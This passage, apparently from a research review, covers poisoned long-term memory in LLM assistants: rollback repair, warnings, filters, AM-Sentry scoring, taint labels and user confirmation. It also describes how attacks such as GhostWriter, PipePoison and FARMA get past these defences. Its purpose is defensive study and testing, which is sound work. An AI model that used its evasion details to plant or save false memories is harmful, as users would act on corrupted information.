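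Their own method, dependency-guided rollback, needs an agent that records which memories, messages and tool results it used at each step. Starting from the faulty memory, a program follows these records forward and collects everything that may depend on it:

A₀ = ⋃ Reach(r(m)), over all m in F

F is the set of faulty memories, and r(m) is the starting point for memory m, usually the step that created it. Reach includes everything that the recorded links lead to from there, but not steps that merely happened later.

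The program then keeps any item in A₀ that also has support from a trusted source outside A₀. It deletes the faulty memories, can set aside memories that depend on them, and repeats only the steps it needs for a new answer. Those set aside remain available for investigation, but the agent can't use them.

If the user had told the assistant that she served Brand X at her daughter's birthday, the check for other support would probably keep that note. Deleting it would erase a true memory, but keeping it may lead the assistant to suggest Brand X again. The check is also lenient, since it keeps an item even when a single trusted source supports only part of it.

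These are the results for the 150 cases, in per cent:

| Repair method | Correct new answer | Failed when repeated | True memories kept | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all memories | 41 | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| Delete every memory the agent had loaded | 34 | 43 | 79 | 19 |
| A language model chooses what to redo | 77 | 12 | 100 | 68 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85 | 27 | 100 | 63 |
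| Rollback with every step redone | 84 | 7 | 100 | 78 |

For the second column of figures, the researchers took the cases with a correct new answer, loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request. The last column combines the first two. For rollback, it is

0.853 × (1 − 0.266) ≈ 0.63

Rollback corrected the immediate answer best, but letting a language model choose what to redo produced more repairs that lasted. Repairs made by redoing every step lasted best, but this took about 24 model calls per case, compared with 5.7 for ordinary rollback. Rollback's repeat failures were concentrated in cases with outdated memories, where the repeat-failure rate was 78.1 per cent, so the overall rate probably overstates the problem for planted memories.

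A full reset did badly because the agents needed the user's true memories to answer correctly. The measure of repeat failures also counts more than false memories coming back. A reset empties the store, so some of the repeat failures after it must have had other causes, such as missing information.

Wang and colleagues also tested 50 cases adapted from a public memory benchmark. Each case had at least one poisoned memory, and most had two to four. Rollback corrected 68 per cent of the answers, and a full reset corrected 6 per cent. Only 2 of the 34 answers that rollback corrected failed when repeated.

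The main test provides little evidence about derived memories. The researchers identified 143 that might have depended on a faulty memory, but 141 had other support, and rollback set none of them aside. Nearly all of the measured repair to the store therefore came from deleting the original faulty memories. The comparison also omits restoring the store from an earlier snapshot.

Other evidence suggests that removing a harmful memory is not enough if items derived from it remain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports a study of agents that store skills, in which removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it, even though the researchers used perfect information about what to remove.

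A real product would have to find which records were derived from the false memory. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes two systems, MemTX and MemoRepair, that repair records derived from a withdrawn one, but they need the software to have declared which records depend on which. The paper proposes another system, Tether, to recover those dependencies. A Bedrock summary has no field for the source of a statement, so a repair program would have little information about which records are connected unless the developer kept separate logs.

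Some methods try to repair memory without a list of known faults. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks suspicious memories for removal after an agent has done something harmful, partly by estimating how much each one contributed to the harm. It reports that attacks succeeded substantially less often in two test settings. A version that Wang and colleagues adapted for their 150 cases removed only 31 per cent of the faulty memories, although the original might have done better. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious records while reinforcing harmless ones, because poisoned memories can be so entangled with true ones that removing them damages both.

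### What remains outside the memory

Repairing the memory does not undo what the assistant has already done, such as sending an email or passing a conversation to an attacker. For this reason, Wang and colleagues limit rollback to the agent's own records. A tool that changes something outside those records needs its own way to reverse the change. In Microsoft's hypothetical example about the cloud provider, deleting the planted recommendation would change the assistant's next answer but not cancel the contract.

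Deleting a false memory also leaves earlier answers unchanged. In ChatGPT, mentions of a deleted memory remain in past conversations, and the user may have copied answers based on it into a budget, a report or an email to a colleague. To correct those answers, she would have to review everything the assistant helped her with since it read the document, which is difficult if she doesn't know when that was.

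## Stopping a false memory before it is saved

Repairing a memory store is slow and can miss copies of a false memory, so it is better to keep the false memory out. The easiest way to try is to tell the model not to save it.

### Warnings and markers

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences of this kind on the same six models, each with a memory tool.

The plain warning is four short rules at the end of the system instructions. Under these rules, the model should treat instructions in a document as data, and should not update memory based on a document alone unless the user directly confirms it.

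The optimised warning came from an automated search using a program called GEPA. GEPA tested a draft on attacks and genuine requests, then a language model studied the failures and proposed a revision. The final version is nearly 2,000 characters long, and its main rule is that the model may save a memory only when the user asks for it in their own typed words. It also describes the usual parts of an injected request, such as a sudden change of subject, a request to save something and an instruction to carry on with the document.

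Marking, which the researchers call "extreme spotlighting", puts each document between labels that identify it as untrusted. A reminder after the document repeats that the model should not save anything from it unless the user confirms. The fourth defence combines marking with the plain warning.

The researchers used the original attack text and an adapted one, which they refined with access to the defended prompts. The table gives the injection rates for behaviour goals in per cent, with the original attack first and the adapted attack second:

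| Model | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Marking | Plain warning and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
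| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The same four rules hardly affected GPT-5.5 but stopped every attack on Gemini, which had saved 88.6 per cent of these memories without a defence. Marking worked well on GPT-5.5 but badly on its predecessor. A developer therefore can't assume that a warning tested on one model will protect the next.

The optimised warning held the original attack to a rate of at most 6.2 per cent, but the adapted attack raised the rate on Kimi to 64.6 per cent. DeepSeek's rate under the adapted attack is 25.2 per cent in both of the paper's tables but 21.8 per cent in its discussion. For action goals, the adapted attack raised Kimi's rate with the optimised warning from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent, while Claude and Gemini stayed at zero.

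An attacker could plausibly obtain the wording of a company's warning, since system instructions for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have leaked. Pulipaka and colleagues used them to build their own copies of the three chatbots. The adapted text wasn't always stronger than the original. For example, it did worse with marking on DeepSeek. An attacker can use whichever text works better, so the higher figure in each pair is the better guide to the risk. Even that figure is a minimum, because a longer search might find a stronger text.

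The optimised warning shows how quickly such a defence can become outdated. An early version handled about 22 of 24 test cases correctly against a weak attack, but only 6 of 24 new cases when the researchers switched to their main attack. Further optimisation raised the score to 24 of 24. The adapted attack then got past the final version on Kimi, although the search had used an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, as one of its two practice targets. In a separate test of 100 attacks, K2.5 still saved something in 38.

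No defence worked on all six models. The optimised warning was best for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, while marking combined with the plain warning was best for GPT-5.5 and Kimi. The comparison does not include marking combined with the optimised warning, which would be an obvious next step.

#### What the warnings cost

A model that never saved anything would also score zero in the table, so Pulipaka and colleagues checked whether genuine requests still worked. They sent each model 70 direct requests to remember something, once with the plain warning and once with the optimised one. The models called the memory tool in 839 of 840 cases, and the saved text matched the request in 95.1 per cent. Most mismatches came from shortening or rewording, and no model systematically refused.

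This test shows that the warnings do not interfere with explicit requests to save something, but assistants also save things without being asked. If a user mentions that she has moved to Lisbon, the model should not save this under the optimised warning's main rule, because she hasn't asked it to. A model that followed the rule strictly would lose much of the convenience of automatic memory. The test also included no documents, so it does not show what happens when a user uploads a contract and asks the assistant to remember the renewal date.

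The optimised warning also includes an instruction to continue with the user's question without mentioning the attack. The user gets an uninterrupted answer but doesn't learn that the document is malicious, so she may give it to another assistant or forward it to a colleague.

These results apply only to memory tools. A developer would have to add a separate warning for a session summariser or memory manager. Marking the document doesn't directly help a manager that reads only the conversation, because the false claim reaches it as part of the assistant's reply.

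### Filtering the text

A filter can remove an attack before the assistant reads it. Amazon's Guardrails filter is meant to do this, though Unit 42 reported no test of it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the best document scanner caught nearly all planted passages and flagged no clean documents, but the planted passages came from 20 fixed templates.

Politely worded attacks are much harder to filter than ones that give orders. *When Agents Remember Too Much* introduces GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories through emails and calendar invitations. One version gives orders, and the other states false facts or makes polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to find injected instructions, detected neither version. GPT-5.4 mini, when asked to look for prompt injection, caught 85 per cent of the messages that gave orders but only 6 per cent of the polite ones, apparently because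 it was responding to the commanding tone.

GhostWriter tested five memory systems, each running on four models. Without a defence, the systems saved the planted text in about 98 per cent of cases. The activation rate, the paper's measure of how often the planted memory later changed the agent's behaviour, averaged about 60 per cent.

### Checking each new memory

The same paper proposes AM-Sentry, which checks each memory before it is saved and has three levels of strictness. At the lowest level, a language model judges only whether the memory would be useful. This stopped few attacks because a false memory, such as a fake new email address for a colleague, would be very useful if it were true.

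At the middle level, the model gives the memory four scores from 0 to 1: usefulness for future tasks (u), trust in the information (r), type (t) and origin (o). Ordinary code then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and admits the memory if U, its overall usefulness, is above 0.4 and V, its danger, is below 0.6. The guidance for scoring type gives an instruction 1.0, a workflow 0.7, a preference 0.5, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. For origin, a statement by the user gets 1.0, a client's email 0.5 and an untrusted email 0.2.

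An instruction from an untrusted email has a danger score of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the code rejects it. An instruction from a client scores 0.5 and passes this test. A new email address from the untrusted sender scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and a plain fact scores 0 whatever its source. The danger test therefore can't reject a false fact. If the model judges the new address essential (u = 1) but gives it no trust (r = 0), U is 0.6 and the code admits it. This gap is serious because the researchers use a false change of address to illustrate their attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the middle level still admitted 70 to 84 per cent of the planted memories.

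The strictest level has seven checks. The most important is whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and a score below 0.6 on that check rejects the memory outright. The check applies to facts as well as instructions. A second model then looks for signs that the planted text has manipulated the first model. On GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strictest level reduced the admission rate for planted memories to 15 per cent on average. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it still admitted 77 per cent.

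AM-Sentry can also check memories when the agent retrieves them. With this check and the strictest level, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks on average changed the agent's behaviour, or 20 per cent on Llama. The 15 and 77 per cent figures are for saved memories rather than changed behaviour, so the difference between the two sets of figures does not measure the effect of the retrieval check alone.

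The defense made the agents only slightly less useful in a simulated working week of emails, meetings and changing deadlines. The researchers scored how closely the agents' answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1, and in their main example most of the reductions were between 0.01 and 0.04. Llama's score fell further because it rejected many genuine memories. The simulation covered only five days, so the effect over a year of real use is unknown. The strictest level also needs up to two extra model calls for each proposed memory.

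The researchers tested AM-Sentry only against attackers who did not know about it, and they chose the weights in its formulas by intuition. The results on Kimi are a reason for caution about both. A false preference for Brand X drinks might also pass without any adaptation. Suppose the first model sees no possible harm in it and gives it full marks except for source and verifiability, where it scores 0. The critical checks for sensitivity and source then average 0.5, and the four minor checks average 0.75. The final score is

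0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60

which is above the minimum of 0.4. The second model might still object, but its job is to look for manipulation of the first, and there has been none.

*MemSentry* (2026) describes a system called MIVL, which scores a proposed memory on factors such as command-like wording, its source and contradictions with other memories. It can then block the memory, clean it, flag it or quarantine it. Quarantine makes mistakes less harmful, because a user could recover a genuine memory that the system had wrongly held back.

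### Eight defences against one attack

Zang and colleagues tested PipePoison against eight defences. The attacker knew nothing about the defences and prepared the text on undefended practice copies. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded from start to finish. Each range covers four settings, which differ in how closely these copies matched the victim's software and models. Without a defence, the range was 67 to 73 per cent.

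| Defence | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Removes statistically unusual text | Little change |
| Llama Guard | Looks for malicious instructions in incoming text | 59–63 |
| GPT-5.4 detector | Looks for attempts to manipulate memory | 51–57 |
| Security prompt | Tells the agent to distrust retrieved memories | 53–61 |
| A-MemGuard | Compares several lines of reasoning to find bad memories | 51–57 |
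| Provenance labels | Mark memories from tools as untrusted | 51–56 |
| Conflict resolution | Finds and merges inconsistent memories | 41–48 |
| Time-aware retrieval | Gives older memories less weight | 49–66 |

Only the first three defences act before the assistant saves anything. The perplexity filter probably failed because PipePoison's text reads like normal prose, while such filters work best on strings of odd characters. Even with a GPT-5.4 detector designed for this kind of attack, the attack succeeded more than half the time.

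Conflict resolution helped most, but the test favoured it because the store held true memories with the correct answers, which the false memory contradicted. If a user had never mentioned her health, a false diagnosis would not contradict anything in the store. The range for time-aware retrieval is wide because the rate depends on what the agent has learned since the attack. After 100 later sessions, the rate was 57 to 66 per cent when the new memories were on other subjects and 49 to 59 per cent when they were on the same subject.

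Another weakness of A-MemGuard is that it looks for a memory that leads to a different conclusion from the rest. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), an attack called FARMA defeats it by flooding the store with forged entries that agree with each other and so become the consensus.

Combining several defences would probably stop more attacks than any one of them, but Zang and colleagues give rates only for single defences.

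### Blocking saves after outside text

Every defence so far relies on a model or a statistical score to detect something suspicious. Ordinary software can instead block every memory save once outside text has entered a conversation, whatever that text contains. Rehberger asked OpenAI for a rule like this in 2024.

The idea comes from an older security technique, taint analysis, which tracks where untrusted data goes inside a program. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* applies it to agent memory in a defence called SENTINEL. In its simplest form, each piece of text gets a label L, which is 1 if the text is trusted and 0 if it is not. Anything computed from several pieces takes the lowest of their labels:

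L(y) = min(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ))

If the system instructions and the user's question have the label 1 and a web page has the label 0, the assistant's reply gets the label 0. The software saves a memory only if its label is 1, so it blocks both false facts and false instructions from the page, however the attacker words them.

The label has to last for the whole conversation, because the model reads its earlier replies each time it writes a new one. A rule that lasted that long would have stopped the Einstein document, which got past Gemini's block because the block lasted only one turn.

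The rule must also cover every memory writer and every way untrusted text can enter a chat, including uploaded files, which OpenAI's ban on using memory after Connectors did not cover. Keeping documents out of the memory writer's input is not enough, because the assistant may repeat a document's false claim in a reply that the writer then reads. A strict version of the rule would let the writer read only what the user typed.

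A complete ban on saving memories after the assistant reads an untrusted document is inconvenient. If a user uploads a report and then mentions that her deadline has moved to Friday, the assistant can't save the new date. An assistant that checks a user's inbox every morning might never remember anything from those conversations. A memory writer that read only the user's typed messages could save the deadline, but it would struggle with a reply like "yes, the second one" because it couldn't see the assistant's question.

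The promotional links would still get through, because they put their requests in the user's message. But the assistant's website can detect that the text came from a link, and could label it as untrusted until the user had edited or approved it.

### Asking the user to confirm

The software can show the user each proposed memory and save it only if the user agrees. This keeps the memory feature available after the assistant has read a document. Confirmation can block both planted facts and planted instructions, as long as the user can tell that the proposed memory is false.

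Its weakness is that people approve things without reading them. Let a be the share of requests that a user reads, and d the share of false memories she recognises when she does read. If she approves everything else, the share of false memories that get through is

1 − ad

In a made-up example, a user reads 90 per cent of the requests to confirm a new memory and spots 90 per cent of the false memories in those she reads, so 19 per cent of false memories are saved. If she reads only one request in ten, 91 per cent are saved, and if she reads none, all of them are, however good she is at spotting false ones.

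Users are likely to read requests for approval less carefully if they get more of them, so an assistant should not ask about every memory. Suppose it saves 20 memories a week, and only three come from conversations that include outside text. If it asks about only those three, the user sees about one request every two days instead of three a day. The assistant would also need to ask before saving memories that come from the promotional links.

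The default also matters. If the software discards a memory when the user ignores the request, inattentive users are protected, unless they click "yes" out of habit. A request that disappears after a few seconds, with the memory saved unless the user objects, would be little better than the existing notices.

Attackers can also get the user to say "yes" to a different question and have the chatbot treat it as approval to save the memory, as Rehberger and SafeBreach both did with Gemini. The plain warning that Pulipaka and colleagues tested has the same weakness, because it allows a save if the user "directly confirms" it and lets the model decide whether the user has done so.

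In a safer design, the user approves each memory outside the conversation. The software, not the model, displays a box with the exact sentence to be stored, the document it came from, and buttons to save or discard it. The model can't press the buttons, and a "thanks" in the chat doesn't count as approval. This would stop attackers from using a user's "yes" to another question as permission to save a memory, but it would not prevent careless approval. The system must also store the sentence exactly as shown, or the saved memory will differ from the one the user approved.

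### Labelling where a memory came from

A provenance label, which records where text came from, lets the software or the model later treat what the user typed differently from what came from a web page. It causes the user little inconvenience, but it doesn't prevent a memory from being saved on its own.

Zang and colleagues tested labels that marked memories from tools as untrusted, so that the agent would give them less weight. The search still retrieved the planted memories almost as often as before, and the attack succeeded in 51 to 56 per cent of cases. The model may ignore a label, as it may ignore any other warning. In a stricter system, the software could block the agent from using any unconfirmed memory from outside when it sends money, emails or files. That would stop many harmful actions, but a false preference could still change a shopping list.

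The software should record the source of a text before any model rewrites it. If a summariser fills in the source instead, an attacker can try to make it write "user", perhaps with imitated speaker labels like those in Dabirsiaghi's tests. Merging memories is also a problem, because if a summary draws on nine chats and one web page, the taint rule marks the whole summary as untrusted. If an assistant summarises everything, its user could soon have no trusted memories left.

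Some systems protect the record with cryptography. *MemSentry* lists one called SMSR, which uses a method called HMAC. The software combines a memory with a secret key to compute a short code, and stores the code with the memory. If someone without the key alters the memory, the code will no longer match, and the software can detect the change. If the code also covers the source label, the software can detect changes to the label too.

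Signing memory entries protects against someone who breaks into the database, which is a different attack. When a document plants a false memory, the assistant's own memory writer saves it and the software signs it as usual. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry, not that the entry is true. In its tests, an attacker who controlled an authorised component could get forged entries past this kind of defence. A document that misled the memory writer would have the same effect, and the attacker would not need to control the writer.

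### Keeping documents away from the decision to save

A more thorough redesign uses one model to plan the task and another to read outside text. The planning model receives only the user's request. The reading model has no tools, and the system treats its output as data rather than instructions. If the user asks for a summary of an article, the plan is to read the article, summarise it and display the summary. The plan has no step for saving a memory, and the article can't add one.

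OpenClaw's advice to pass untrusted messages to a separate reader is part of this arrangement. The reader's output also has to be kept separate, because the calendar attack on Gemini got through in the output of the reading agent. A safe version would show the summary to the user without letting the planning model read it as part of the conversation.

This design prevents an injected instruction from triggering a save, and it keeps a false fact out of memory if the user never asked the assistant to remember it. But the assistant is less flexible because it fixes its plan in advance. It can't add a tool that it turns out to need halfway through a document, and it will have trouble when the user wants it to follow the instructions on a form. Follow-up questions about a summary are also awkward if the planning model hasn't received the summary.

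Planning, provenance labels and user confirmation do not stop a false memory when the user herself asks to save it. Suppose she uploads a notice that appears to come from her landlord and asks the assistant to remember the new account number. The plan includes a save because she requested one, the model that reads the notice extracts the number accurately, and the provenance label identifies the notice as the source. She confirms the memory because it matches the notice. If the notice is forged, the assistant saves a false number even though every rule worked as designed. To catch the error, someone would have to check the number against another source, such as an earlier rent payment or a call to the landlord.
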